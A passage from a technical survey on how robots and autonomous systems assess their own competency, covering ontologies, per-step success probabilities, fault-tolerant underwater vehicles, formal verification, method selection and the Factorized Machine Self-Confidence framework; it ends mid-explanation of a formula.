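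The simplest version is a lookup table, like the self-confidence values that Hutchins and colleagues coded by hand. During a task, their display alerts the operator to gaps in the machine's perception or decision-making. The designers do nearly all of the reasoning, and the software only looks up the right value. Israelsen and Ahmed object that the designers must foresee every scenario. This soon becomes a heavy burden, because ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as rain, darkness or a failed sensor, make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenarios, and an eleventh doubles that.

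Most other knowledge-based methods store facts about parts and steps instead of finished verdicts, and leave the software to work out the verdict. Building one takes five steps:

1. List the system's parts and what each of them lets it do.
2. For each step of the task, write down what must be true before it starts, what must stay true while it runs, and what will be true afterwards.
3. Add numbers where experts have them, such as a step's success rate or a sensor's minimum temperature. The competency standard, for example a latest arrival time, is expert knowledge of the same kind.
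4. Answer questions by inference. To find out whether the system can do a task, the software looks for steps that lead to the goal and checks the requirements of each one.
5. Keep the record current when a part breaks, the software changes or new results come in.

If each of the ten conditions affects the truck independently, ten rules replace the 1,024 entries. Conditions that matter only in combination need extra rules.

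### Ontologies

The facts in the first step often go into an ontology. *Use of Competency Questions in Ontology Engineering* (2023) repeats the standard definition of an ontology as a formal and explicit specification of a shared conceptualization. In practice, an ontology lists kinds of things and their relations precisely enough for a program to draw conclusions. "Shared" means that different people and programs use the terms in the same way.

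An ontology for a small household robot might have the general terms "component" and "capability" and these rules:

- A robot with a camera can see objects.
- A robot with an arm and a working gripper can grasp objects.
- A robot that can see objects, grasp them and drive can fetch them.

The designer then adds facts about one robot, which has wheels, a camera, an arm and a working gripper. A program called a reasoner applies the rules and concludes that this robot can fetch things, although nobody entered that fact. If the gripper breaks and someone updates its entry, the conclusion no longer follows, and the reasoner can trace the change to the gripper. A second robot with a suction cup needs one new rule about grasping, and the rule about fetching still works.

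*Ontological Component-based Description of Robot Capabilities* (2023) infers a robot's capabilities from its parts, so the robot can answer "What can you do?" as well as questions about a specific action, such as "Can you fetch the cup?" Most earlier approaches answered only the second kind of question, by starting from an action and checking whether the robot had the parts for it.

The Web Ontology Language, which many robot ontologies use, treats a missing fact as unknown. If nobody has recorded whether a robot has a gripper, the reasoner can't conclude either that the robot can grasp or that it can't. Many planning programs instead make the closed-world assumption, which treats any fact missing from their description as false. A supervisor should know which convention a robot follows, because under the closed-world assumption "no" might mean either that the robot lacks a gripper or that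 nobody recorded whether it has one.

### Conditions and success rates for each step

A robot that has a gripper can still drop the cup. To estimate how likely a task is to succeed, Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, attach a probability to each action that a robot can perform. Each action has a script. The script for a dance, for example, contains:

- preconditions, which must hold at the start: the arms are down and the head is straight
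- seven steps, such as raising the arms and looking left
- an operating condition, which must hold throughout: the robot is standing
- a postcondition, which holds after success: the robot has danced
- a success probability of 0.9

Before a mission, the robot searches its scripts for one whose postcondition matches the goal. It checks that it can perform every step, then reports the script's stored probability of success. For an action it has never performed as a whole, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If a basic movement is new, the robot assumes a probability of 0.5. This default can be misleading, since a dance of seven untried movements would get 0.5⁷, or less than 1 percent, only because nobody has tried them.

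During the mission, the robot checks the preconditions before each step, monitors the operating conditions, and checks the postconditions afterwards. It also records which steps it has finished and why any step failed. If the robot falls over while looking left, the record shows which step failed and that the robot was no longer standing. After the mission, the robot updates its success probabilities.

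Frasca and colleagues demonstrated the system on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot described its dance and gave its chance of success as 0.9, a value the researchers had entered. Partway through the dance, it paused and correctly named its previous, current and next steps. Afterward, it gave its chance of success as 0.91667. This value would result if the original 0.9 counted as 4.5 successes in five attempts and the completed dance added one more success, making 5.5 in six.

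One successful dance shows that the parts of the system work together, but not that its probabilities are accurate. The demonstrated version also lacked parts of the design. The robot did not yet leave finished steps out of the calculation, so halfway through the dance it would still have reported 0.9. It could report its updated probability afterwards, but couldn't yet explain a failure.

### A four-step task

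Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup. The success rates below are invented, and the last column is the chance that the robot completes all the earlier steps and then fails at this one.

| Step | Success rate | Chance that the task fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the shelf | 0.98 | 2.0% |
| Find the cup | 0.95 | 4.9% |
| Grasp the cup | 0.90 | 9.3% |
| Carry it back | 0.97 | 2.5% |

The chance of completing the whole task is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97, or about 81 percent. Half of all failures happen at the grasp, so improving that step would help most. Perfect driving to the shelf would raise the total only to 83 percent. If the robot can try the grasp twice, the grasping step fails only when both attempts do, so its success rate rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 and the total to about 89 percent.

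The benefit of the retry depends on the two attempts failing independently. If every failed grasp is due to a cup that is too slippery for this gripper, the second attempt also fails and the total stays at 81 percent. If half of the failed grasps are due to slippery cups and the rest to chance, a retry raises the total to about 86 percent.

Failures in different steps can also have a common cause, such as poor light, in which case multiplying the rates can give too low a total. If the failures never occur in the same run, the robot succeeds in 100 − 2 − 5 − 10 − 3 = 80 percent of runs. If every other failure happens only in runs where the grasp would also fail, it succeeds in 90 percent. Without a retry, the total must therefore be between 80 and 90 percent, as long as each rate is a correct average over all runs. The range is much wider for a longer task. With twenty steps that each succeed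 97 percent of the time, multiplication gives 54 percent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40 to 97 percent.

Multiplying the success rates of a task's steps gives the task's exact average success rate, whatever causes the failures, if each rate was measured in runs of that task where the earlier steps had succeeded. A robot that learned to find cups in one task and to grasp them in another doesn't have such rates.

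Even a correct average can be a poor guide to the next run. Suppose the light is dim on one run in ten. Finding the cup succeeds 99 percent of the time in good light and 59 percent in dim light, and grasping it succeeds 95 and 45 percent of the time. The averages are still 95 and 90 percent, as in the table. But the robot completes the task in about 89 percent of runs in good light and 25 percent in dim light, so an estimate of 81 percent is too low in good light and far too high in dim light.

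Frasca and colleagues acknowledge that their robot has this problem. It keeps one probability for each action regardless of its surroundings, so it would use the same probability for moving an object on an empty table and on a cluttered one. They suggest simulating the action in the new surroundings with a physics simulator, but note that the robot would then need accurate models of the objects there.

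### Knowledge about the robot's own state

A condition such as "the gripper works" is useful only if the robot can check it. In *Humanoid Introspection*, Infantino, Pilato and colleagues (2013) describe how a humanoid robot can use information about its physical components and software modules to observe its own state and put it into words. In a shorter paper by the same group, *A practical approach to Humanoid Introspection* (2013), a self-organizing map turns this information into a spatial picture of the robot's state. This map is a neural network that places similar inputs close together on a grid. An ontology gives each state a meaning, and a conversational program uses it to answer people's questions.

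A year earlier, the group had reported experiments on a humanoid robot in *Human-robot interaction based on introspective capability* (Pilato, Rizzo and colleagues, 2012). They encoded the robot's physical structure and functions in an ontology so that it could describe in natural language its state and how it perceived its surroundings. Such descriptions can help someone find out what is wrong with the robot. But a report that one motor is running hot becomes a competency self-assessment only when the motor is linked to the task.

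*Functional Self-Awareness and Metacontrol for Underwater Robot Autonomy* (Aguado, Milosevic and colleagues, 2021) makes that connection for the UX-1, a spherical vehicle half a metre wide that explores flooded mines. People can do little to help it once it is underground. Four of its eight thrusters move it forward and back, and the other four move it up and down.

The ontology has two parts. One contains general terms for any machine, including objectives, components and "function designs", which are alternative ways to perform a function. The other describes the UX-1. It contains five designs for each direction of movement, one that uses all four thrusters and four that each do without a different one. Each design has a label of high or low performance. When a thruster fails, the reasoner applies three rules:

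1. If the design in use needs the failed thruster, that design is in error.
2. If the design in use is in error, so is the objective it serves.
3. Every design that needs the failed thruster is unavailable.

When an objective is in error, the vehicle switches to the best design still available. Suppose a forward thruster fails while the vehicle is descending a shaft. Descending doesn't need that thruster, so only the third rule applies and the vehicle continues its descent. When it reaches the tunnel and has to move forward, the four-thruster design is already unavailable, so it starts with the correct three-thruster design.

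Aguado and colleagues tested this in a simulator on a short route down a shaft, along a tunnel and back. They ran the mission once without a failure, once with a failed forward thruster and once with a failed vertical one. They compared the results with those of a simpler remedy, which shuts down the matching thruster on the opposite side to keep the forces balanced.

| Simulated failure | Mission time with the ontology | Mission time with the simpler remedy | Typical distance from the planned path |
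|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 s | not applicable | 0.12 m |
| Forward thruster | 169 s | 203 s | 0.19 m |
| Vertical thruster | 88 s | 113 s | 0.23 m |

The vehicle finished the route in every run, and the ontology saved 25 to 34 seconds compared with the simpler remedy. The ontology took 1.1 to 1.8 seconds to respond to a failure, while the simpler remedy took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds. Diagnostic messages reported the failures to the software, so these runs provide little evidence of how well the vehicle would detect a thruster that is slowly wearing out.

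The ontology is much cruder at self-assessment than at repair. It labels every design with a missing thruster "low performance", even though losing the forward thruster made the mission take 2.4 times as long and losing the vertical one increased the time by only about a quarter. Aguado and colleagues attribute the difference to the route, which had a longer horizontal part. A supervisor worried about the battery would need an estimate of the mission time, which the label doesn't provide.

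The vehicle is also limited to the designs its engineers wrote. If two thrusters for the same direction fail, it reports that no design is available. This warning is useful, but it doesn't mean the vehicle can't move, because nobody worked out whether the two remaining thrusters would be enough. Covering every pair of failures would take six more designs for each direction.

### Confidence from surviving contingencies

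An engineer who adds those designs gives the vehicle more ways to recover, so its confidence could reasonably rise. Kuter and Miller's counter-planning method turns this idea into an indicator. Israelsen and colleagues describe it as a method for agents that make the closed-world assumption and plan with symbols, meaning explicit statements about actions and their effects. An agent is more confident in a plan that provides for more contingencies.

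Suppose the truck has two possible routes for a delivery, and its designer has listed ten things that could go wrong. On the city route, which has many side streets, the truck can cope with eight of the ten. On the motorway, it can cope with five. By a simple count, the city route would be better.

However, a count doesn't reflect how often each problem occurs. If the two problems that defeat the city plan each happen on one run in twenty, that plan fails about 10 percent of the time. If the five that defeat the motorway plan each happen on one run in a thousand, it fails about 0.5 percent of the time. A designer could also raise the score by adding trivial problems that any plan survives. Taking probabilities into account would correct for both flaws. Israelsen and colleagues say that Kuter and Miller's general notion of self-confidence includes the probability of success, along with how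 much that probability depends on uncertain data. They describe no tests of counter-planning or of Hutchins's indicators.

Counting contingencies can still be useful when nobody has good probabilities. A plan that depends on a single bridge is fragile no matter how unlikely the bridge is to close, and the designer can discover this without data on how often bridges close.

### A document written by an AI agent

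All of these systems require experts to write the knowledge down. Guarino and colleagues gave most of that work to an AI agent in iAm.md. It is a standard for a plain-text document about one particular robot, together with software that produces the document. People designed the standard's fixed structure, which covers the robot's body, motors, sensors and software functions, as well as what remains unknown.

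A language-model agent fills in the document once per deployment, using the robot's configuration files and live software. A second agent then receives the document and a task, and either writes and runs a program or reports that the task is blocked.

If the first agent can't establish a value, it has to write "unknown". The document also distinguishes between the robot accepting a command and the command having the intended effect. For example, a message that the gripper closed successfully means only that its fingers moved as instructed. The robot in the experiment had no sensor to detect whether it was still holding anything, so the document lists that as unknown. Without this warning, an agent could easily mistake the message for proof of a successful grasp.

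Guarino and colleagues tested the document on a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm. The task was to pick up a drink can and put it on a sofa. Two agents used the same language model and received the same request and specification, but only one had the document. Each had up to 110 minutes and four attempts to produce a program that could complete the task unattended after the simulator was reset.

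| | With the document | Without the document |
|---|---|---|
| Verified completion | after 50.4 minutes | not within the budget |
| Successful grasps | 4 of 10 | 0 of 19 |
| Calls to the language model | 103 | 186 |
| Failed steps reported | 22 | 48 |

Much of the difference came from the document's facts about the arm. The agent without the document had to discover the gripper's properties by trial and error, and its first 13 attempts to calculate a position for the arm failed.

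Each condition was run only once. If the 29 grasps were independent and the document made no difference, the agent with the document would get all four successes less than 1 percent of the time. But the grasps weren't independent, since each agent kept revising a single program, and one bad early decision could have caused all 19 of the other agent's attempts to fail. Language models also vary from run to run, so a second pair of runs could turn out quite differently.

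The experiment is also only indirect evidence about self-assessment. It shows that an agent with the document built a working program sooner. Guarino and colleagues then asked the same agent to move a cube to the other side of a table, which took 94.5 minutes. The robot could do both tasks, so neither tested whether the agent would recognise an impossible task and report it as blocked. A test of that would mix possible and impossible requests and count the agent's errors on each.

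### What expert knowledge adds and what it costs

The main advantage of written knowledge is that a system can use it before it has any experience. With a recorded temperature limit for its sensors, the truck can refuse a freezing run on its first day, whereas a learning-based method would need data from failed cold runs. This matters most for failures that are too rare or too costly to learn from. For example, learning from experience that a vehicle can't climb with a failed thruster could mean losing several vehicles in a mine.

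Knowledge-based methods also give reasons for their assessments. A learned detector may give a run a failure score of 0.8 without indicating why, whereas a rule that rejects the run identifies the sensors and the temperature limit. The dispatcher can then wait until noon or have better sensors fitted. The dispatcher can also notice if the reason is wrong, for example because a mechanic replaced those sensors last week.

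That example also shows that keeping the database current takes work. If the old limit stays in the database, the truck will reject runs it could complete. If the database lists a part that no longer works, the truck will accept runs it can't complete, which is more dangerous. Generating the record automatically reduces the work, but a document that an agent writes once per deployment won't reflect a gripper that wears out a month later. Some logical languages make updating harder. The rules in the UX-1's ontology can add conclusions but never withdraw them, so separate code has to clear the old error after a repair.

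Gaps in the rules are harder to notice than outdated entries. If no rule mentions ice on the road, the truck may pass every check and then slide into a ditch. The designer-written assumption checkers in Cao and colleagues' method have the same weakness, so that method also measures progress. A purely knowledge-based assessment made before departure has no progress to measure. The designer can at least have the system report which conditions it checked, so that a dispatcher who sees ice outside will notice that it isn't on the list.

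Knowledge-based methods also work poorly when there are many uncertainties at once. Israelsen and colleagues note that these methods need dedicated reasoning software and task-specific knowledge, and that they typically don't scale well to problems such as the doughnut delivery. An expert can write a rule that the truck must stay away from the gang, but can't easily write one that gives the chance of capture, because that depends on where the gang is, where it will turn at each junction, what the sensors detect and how the truck responds. Fully describing ten uncertain conditions that influence one another may take up to 1,023 separate probabilities, which is as bad as the lookup table. Simulating the delivery a thousand times is much easier than specifying all those probabilities.

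### How formal verification differs

Like knowledge-based assessment, formal verification reasons from an explicit description. But it proves that a specified model has a specified property, rather than estimating whether a particular system in its present state can do a task. For example, it might prove that the truck never occupies the same junction as the gang before reaching its goal. Engineers write such properties in a formal language, often linear temporal logic, which describes how events may follow one another over time.

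On a small road network, a program can check every combination of positions for the truck and the gang, and every move either could make. If none of them leads to a capture, the property always holds for the model. A thousand successful rollouts would be weaker evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. If the property doesn't hold, the program can often produce a sequence of moves that violates it, which the designer can use to find the problem. Some tools can also construct a policy that is certain to satisfy the specification, if one exists.

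Israelsen and colleagues list several obstacles. Ordinary users and designers find it hard to translate what they want into formal logic. The computation also grows quickly. A network of 10,000 junctions has 100 million combinations of positions for one truck and one gang, and a second gang raises this to a trillion. Chance is another obstacle, because the statement "the truck is always safe" is false if the gang has even a tiny probability of catching it. A dispatcher who accepts one loss in twenty needs to check a different property, such as whether the probability of capture is at most 5 percent. Proving this takes more computation and often requires simplifying the model.

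A proof also depends on the model being right. If the model assumes that the gang stays on the roads, a proof that the truck is safe can be valid and still not cover a gang that cuts across a field. An ontology with the same mistake would also cause the truck to misjudge its safety.

Israelsen and colleagues regard formal methods and their own self-assessments as complementary, and the robot fetching a cup shows how the two could fit together. Verification could prove that each step in the plan produces what the next step requires, so the robot never tries to carry a cup before grasping it. It couldn't establish that the grasp succeeds 90 percent of the time, because that number is an input to the model and has to come from trials, a simulator or an expert's guess.

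## Choosing a family of methods for a given task

Few designers have all three of a good simulator, a long log of past runs and experts with time to spare, so the choice depends largely on which of these are available. No published experiment appears to have run methods from all three families on the same task, so the advice below is based on the methods' assumptions rather than measured comparisons.

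### Six questions, in order

1. What decision will the assessment inform, and when? The answer fixes the deadline and the kind of estimate the system has to produce.
2. Is there a world model accurate enough to simulate the outcome? If so, a test-based method is a candidate.
3. Are there enough labelled runs from similar conditions? If so, a learning-based method is a candidate.
4. Can experts list the relevant capabilities and limits? If so, a knowledge-based method is a candidate.
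5. How much computing time is available? Drop any candidate that can't produce an answer before the decision.
6. What does a wrong "yes" cost compared with a wrong "no"? The ratio sets how confident the system must be. Drop any candidate with too little evidence to reach that level.

If several candidates remain, the one that best predicted the results of recent real runs is the one to try first. If none remains, the system should report that its competency is unknown.

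The choice of method depends partly on the kind of estimate needed. A dispatcher choosing between two trucks needs only a correct ranking, while one who tolerates one loss in twenty needs an accurate probability. A mechanic deciding what to repair needs a method that can identify a cause, such as a rule, rather than one that gives only a score. Norton and colleagues note that not every form of self-assessment is possible in every problem. They also define forecasting time as the time between when a failure is predicted and when it happens. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to take the controls, a detector with a forecasting time of two seconds warns them too late.

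To judge a world model, a designer should replay both successes and failures in it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *World Models Dream of Success* with a released model that scores how well a robot's actions will turn out. On one set of simulated tasks, the model gave success-like scores to 79 percent of the action sequences that had failed. On another set it did so for under 3 percent, but it also predicted failure for nearly all the sequences that had succeeded. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 on both sets, so it couldn't tell success from failure. A designer who had replayed only failures would have approved the model for the second set. Some systems have no suitable model to test because they learned their policy without one. Israelsen and colleagues note that full outcome predictions are much harder to get for these systems.

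The number of failures among the labelled runs matters more than the total number of runs. A random split into training and test runs can hide a shortage of runs from conditions similar to those the system will face, so it is better to hold out a whole building or the latest month for testing. If the predictor does well on the random split but badly on the held-out building, the designer doesn't yet have enough runs from similar conditions.

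Experts can test their list of rules by counting how many recent failures it would have predicted. A gap in the list can delay a warning. In a run by Cao and colleagues, walls appeared in a simulated maze after the robot's 15th move, and an assumption check detected them at once. The forecast based on such checks dropped for only two moves, because the robot was still getting closer to its goal. The robot kept hitting walls from about move 29, but this forecast didn't respond until move 36 because no assumption check covered collisions.

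Computing time is mainly a constraint on test-based methods, since rules and learned detectors usually take far less time than rollouts. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a robot planner that rehearses each plan in 16 simulated runs, which gives the estimated success rate a standard error of up to 0.125. This can be enough to choose between plans, especially as the planner tests them all under the same 16 sets of conditions, but not to show that a plan meets a strict standard. Cutting the standard error to 0.02 could take 625 runs. The estimate is also too optimistic if the planner has revised the plan to do well in those same runs, so the final assessment should use new runs.

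In the earlier example, a lost load cost ten times as much as a needless cancellation, so sending the truck was worthwhile only above a 91 percent chance of success. Suppose a person can determine whether the delivery would succeed, at half the cost of a needless cancellation. Sending the truck without asking is then cheapest only above 95 percent, and cancelling without asking only below 50 percent. Between 50 and 95 percent, the system should ask. Norton and colleagues describe a metric with the same structure, which gives separate rewards for a correct decision, an incorrect one and no decision.

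More evidence is also needed when a wrong "yes" would have serious consequences. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent, so they can't justify sending the truck without asking.

### How the families compare

| Family | What it assumes | What it needs | Question it answers best | Main cost | Typical failure | Sign of that failure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
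| Test-based | The model matches the real task | A predictive model and a measurable outcome | How likely is this run to meet the standard? | Building the model and running it | The model omits something important, and more rollouts repeat the error | Real results keep falling outside the predicted range, even after reassessment |
| Learning-based | Future runs resemble past ones | Labelled runs, with enough failures to test the predictor | How have situations like this one turned out? | Collecting and labelling runs | The task, the policy or the surroundings change | Runs with the same score start to fail more often, or new inputs lie far from all stored ones |
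| Knowledge-based | The rules are complete and up to date | Experts, and sensors that can check the conditions | Does the system have what the task requires? | Writing the rules and maintaining them | A rule is missing or an entry is out of date | Runs fail after passing every check, or succeed when a person overrides a refusal |

Published comparisons cover only parts of this table. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) first reported the charger-robot experiment, in which forecasts that combined assumption checks with progress did best overall. But every forecast relied on similar moments in past runs, so the experiment compared different kinds of input to a learned predictor rather than a knowledge-based method with a learning-based one.

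*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) comes closer to comparing learning with simulation. One planner chose sequences of skills using learned estimates of success, while another ran forward simulations to find sequences that would succeed. The best version of the learned planner nearly matched the simulating one, and its predictions of success had little error. This suggests that learned estimates can replace slow rollouts when the training data are good. We can infer little from this about a world model with errors, because the simulating planner had access to the true outcomes.

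Other comparisons are between methods in the same family. For example, *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) tests a learning-based predictor that uses camera images against another that relies on how often the robot has failed before.

### Four constructed cases

The following cases and their numbers are invented.

A delivery company must decide each evening whether to send its truck out the next morning. Its simulator's forecasts have matched the last 200 deliveries, and the dispatcher tolerates one loss in twenty. A test-based method is the first choice because experts can't easily write rules for the truck's chance of capture, and there is a whole night for computing.

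The rollouts would not reflect a change in the gang's tactics. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that high fuel prices might lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush, but the simulated gang would keep chasing. If the simulator predicts a 3 percent loss rate and the truck then loses 5 of its next 40 loads, the dispatcher should stop relying on the forecast, because so many losses would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the forecast were correct. Until someone corrects the simulator, recent results from all the company's trucks are a better guide.

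A warehouse robot arm has logged 40,000 attempts to pick up items, of which 800 failed. Before each pick, it has a fraction of a second to decide whether to try or to pass the item to a person. A learning-based method should be the first choice here because the log has plenty of failures, a scale under the bin labels each attempt automatically, and soft packaging is hard to simulate. A wrong decision either way wastes at most a few seconds of work.

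Choosing a learned predictor requires testing the candidates on the warehouse's own log, because which one is more accurate can depend on the task. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), one detector was right on 56 percent of runs of a sorting task and another on 67 percent. On a stacking task, the first was right on 75 percent of runs and the second on 69 percent.

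The warehouse predictor would miss problems with new packaging that looks like the old. Suppose a supplier switches to slippery bags, and the predictor gives each a 95 percent chance of success. If 20 of the first 100 picks fail instead of about 5, the warehouse should use a simple rule to send that supplier's bags to a person until the arm has made enough supervised attempts for the designer to refit the predictor.

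A knowledge-based method is the better start for an underwater inspection vehicle that has made 400 dives with only three failures. Three failures are far too few to train or test a predictor, but the vehicle's engineers know the depth rating of the hull, the power drawn by each thruster and the minimum battery charge for a safe return. The method can use these figures to reject any dive that would break a known limit. This suits the task because wrongly approving a dive could lose the vehicle, while wrongly rejecting one delays an inspection by a day.

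A set of rules that checks each condition separately would miss a combination of conditions that are each acceptable alone, such as a moderately strong current and a slightly worn battery. Two aborted dives that had passed every check would be enough reason to look for another method. If the engineers have a simulator of currents and power use that reproduces the logged dives, they should use rollouts to estimate the remaining charge and keep the rules for fixed limits such as depth.

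The household robot is the hardest case because its owner can ask for anything, from watering a plant to finding a lost earring. The robot has no accurate simulator of the house and no record of most requests. The least bad first choice is a knowledge-based check of whether it has the parts and skills for each step. This can rule out carrying a 10 kg box with an arm rated for 2 kg, but passing the check shows only that the task isn't known to be impossible. For example, the check would miss that a watering can's handle is too slippery for the gripper.

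When a robot has no record on the requested task, it is safer to report the record on a similar task, labelled with that task's name, than to ask a language model for a probability. The sample report in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* does this and also describes how the earlier attempts failed. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) includes a planning prompt that asks a language model for a probability, with an instruction not to anchor on 0.8, but the answer is still not a measured success rate. Once the robot has watered plants in this house 50 times, its own record should replace the one from the similar task for that request.

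### When the system should report "unknown"

Suppose the household robot has to cross an open metal grating for the first time. It has no valid model of how its wheels behave on grating, no past runs on anything similar and no rule that applies, so none of the three families can support a confident answer. A useful report would be: "The chance of success is unknown. No simulator, past runs or rules cover metal grating. Battery and load are within limits. A short supervised trial would help." The robot should then wait for a decision or take an action already known to be safe.

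A report of "50 percent" would be worse, because it could also mean that the robot succeeded in 500 of 1,000 accurate rollouts. Norton and colleagues similarly separate uncertainty from predicted performance, because a robot can be highly confident that it will fail. Frasca and colleagues give an untried movement a default probability of 0.5, which blurs this distinction unless the report labels it as a default.

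A system should also report "unknown" when its estimate is too imprecise for the decision. If the standard is 95 percent and the evidence is consistent with anything from 55 to 100 percent, the system should report that range and state that it can't tell whether it meets the standard.

Systems don't reach this answer automatically, because a method from any family can return a verdict about conditions it doesn't cover. A designer therefore has to add a separate check for each method:

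- For a world model, check whether its predictions have matched real observations under these conditions. Israelsen and colleagues note that the truck can't do this before its first delivery on a new road network, so a forecast of 96 percent should carry the words "if the model is right".
- For a learned predictor, check how far the present situation is from the training runs. Cao and colleagues recommend adding such a check to their own method, after it stayed optimistic about a robot with badly damaged wheels.
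- For a set of rules, list the conditions that the robot has detected but no rule covers.

These checks can miss a difference that the sensors don't register, and a designer can make them too strict. A robot that answers "unknown" to every request never wrongly predicts success, but it does no work. Norton and colleagues suggest plotting the share of tasks a robot rejects against its performance on the ones it accepts. Suppose a robot would succeed at 70 of 100 requests. If it declines the 20 it is least sure of, and 15 of those would have failed, its success rate on the rest rises to 81 percent. If it declines 50, of which 27 would have failed, the rate rises to 94 percent, but it has turned down 23 requests that it could have carried out. An owner might prefer the first setting for a robot that fetches slippers and the second for one that carries hot soup.

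## Combining the three families in one system

Two of the four constructed cases combined methods from more than one family. The warehouse arm needed a rule about one supplier's slippery bags as well as its learned predictor, and the underwater vehicle could use rollouts to estimate its battery charge while a rule enforced its depth limit. Real systems often combine families too, because each kind of method depends on something another kind can supply.

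A test needs a standard, which people have to set. It often also needs a world model, and designers increasingly train these models on data. For the truck, a dispatcher sets the limit of one loss in twenty, and records of past chases could make the simulated gang more realistic.

A learned predictor needs labels and a threshold. *VLAConf* (2026), a confidence method for vision-language-action models, uses labelled outcomes only in the second of its two steps. It first scores how well the model's internal activations match those from successful demonstrations, then uses the labelled outcomes to turn this score into a probability of success. Without the labels, the score would only measure how familiar a situation is.

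When a system uses its uncertainty to decide whether to act or defer, the choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of uncertainty measure. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compared several measures on three activity-recognition benchmarks. Once the underlying model was competent enough for its uncertainty to be useful, the measures led to similar decisions, while the choice of threshold had a much larger effect. Data alone can't determine the threshold, because somebody has to decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

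A knowledge base often needs probabilities. Experts can guess these, and data from past runs can improve the guesses. Frasca and colleagues entered a success rate of 0.9 for their robot's dance, and the robot revised that figure after performing the dance.

Sometimes the same information moves between families. The robot built by Guarino and colleagues combines a written description of itself, a map of the objects its camera has seen and live checks of its software. When an attempt failed, the robot could add a check to its program to prevent a repeat, and it kept those checks when the task changed from moving a can to moving a cube. It learned the checks from experience, stored them as rules and ran them as tests.

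### Does the classification still work?

This mixing suggests that the three families are better for classifying components than whole systems. Israelsen and colleagues describe their framework as mainly test-based but "something of a hybrid", because it also trains a model on data and relies on experts to encode competency standards. Every self-assessment needs a standard from outside the system. If supplying that standard counts as encoding expert knowledge, every self-assessment is partly knowledge-based, and the label doesn't distinguish one system from another.

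It would be more useful to treat the standard as an input and classify only the parts that produce the estimate. Learned world models would still be hard to classify, because a learning-based method fits a model of the system's competency, whereas a learned world model may predict only where a drone will be in one second. If the families are defined strictly, rollouts in that model are a test-based method with a trained part, though a looser definition would make the whole system a hybrid.

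It matters where each part of a combined system came from, though the label given to the whole system makes little practical difference. If the drone's world model was trained without data from strong wind, its forecasts may fail in strong wind, however the system is classified. A designer can therefore still use the three families as a checklist, checking whether conditions differ from those the learned parts were trained on, whether the rules have missing or outdated entries, and whether the tests rely on wrong models.

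### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

The five indicators in this framework follow the steps of a decision, from understanding the request to predicting the result:

| Indicator | Question for the truck | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Do the truck's model and rewards describe the job the dispatcher has in mind? | Ideas only |
| Model validity | Do the truck and the gang behave as the model predicts? | Partial versions, such as the surprise index |
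| Solver quality | Has the planner found a good policy? | Implemented |
| Expected outcomes | Will this policy meet the dispatcher's standard? | Implemented |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs by this truck and others suggest? | Ideas only |

The two implemented indicators are the easiest to compute because a planner already produces policies and rewards that a program can compare. Israelsen and Ahmed point out that the work on both assumed ideal values for the earlier steps, meaning that the truck understood the dispatcher perfectly and its model matched the world.

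Intent alignment is harder because it involves two problems. The first is whether the rewards rank results as the user would, and researchers have methods for this, such as inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour. The second is whether the model includes everything relevant to the task. If the dispatcher cares about potholes and the truck's model leaves them out, no choice of rewards can make the truck avoid them. Israelsen and colleagues know of no current technique for measuring this coverage. Any such measure would also have to give the same score to different models that describe the task equally well.

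To assess model validity, the truck can use standard statistical tests of how well its model fits its recorded runs. These tests are harder to apply when the model is a simulator or a neural network without explicit transition probabilities. Past experience is the broadest indicator because it could draw on related tasks and on other companies' trucks. Israelsen and colleagues suggest it could override model validity or solver quality in some cases, but they don't give a formula for it.

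The indicators also affect one another. For example, dividing the truck's map into smaller sections should raise model validity, because the model then matches real driving more closely, but it also gives the planner more positions to evaluate. Without more computing time, the planner may produce a worse policy, which would lower solver quality.

### Solver quality

Solver quality measures how well the truck's planner performs compared with a planner that the designer trusts. It can be high even when the outcome score is low. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a skilled athlete who is far behind in a game and knows that winning is nearly impossible.

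The ideal comparison would be with the optimal policy, but the truck would already be using that policy if it could compute it. The trusted planner therefore only has to be a good reference, and it can use far more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on board.

Israelsen and colleagues chose to compare planners by their distributions of total reward, because a designer can simulate those for any kind of planner. They considered two other methods. Comparing the value each planner assigns to every state doesn't work if one planner considers only the states it can reach soon. Comparing how many states each planner covers is misleading, because a planner can cover every state badly.

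The remaining problem is that running the trusted planner on every new task would take too long. Israelsen and colleagues borrow a solution from research that predicts an algorithm's running time from the features of a problem. They train a surrogate, which is a fast model that predicts the trusted planner's rewards without running it:

1. Run the trusted planner on many training tasks and simulate the rewards its policies earn.
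2. Train the surrogate to predict the mean and spread of those rewards from features of the task, such as the number of junctions.
3. Before a new delivery, use the surrogate to predict what the trusted planner would earn.
4. Simulate the truck's own planner, called the candidate, on the same delivery.
5. Compare the two distributions.

Only the first two steps need the trusted planner, and the designer can do them long before the truck leaves.

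The comparison uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. If both are roughly normal, with means μ_T and μ_C and standard deviations σ_T and σ_C for the trusted and candidate planners, then

H² = 1 − √(2σ_Tσ_C / (σ_T² + σ_C²)) × e^(−(μ_T − μ_C)² / (4(σ_T² + σ_C²)))

The distance alone has two shortcomings. It doesn't show which planner is better, and it ignores whether the difference is large enough to matter. Suppose one planner always earns almost exactly 1 and the other almost exactly 2. Their distributions barely overlap, so H is close to 1, but the difference is trivial if rewards on other tasks run from −1000 to 1000. The formula therefore adds a sign and a scaling factor:

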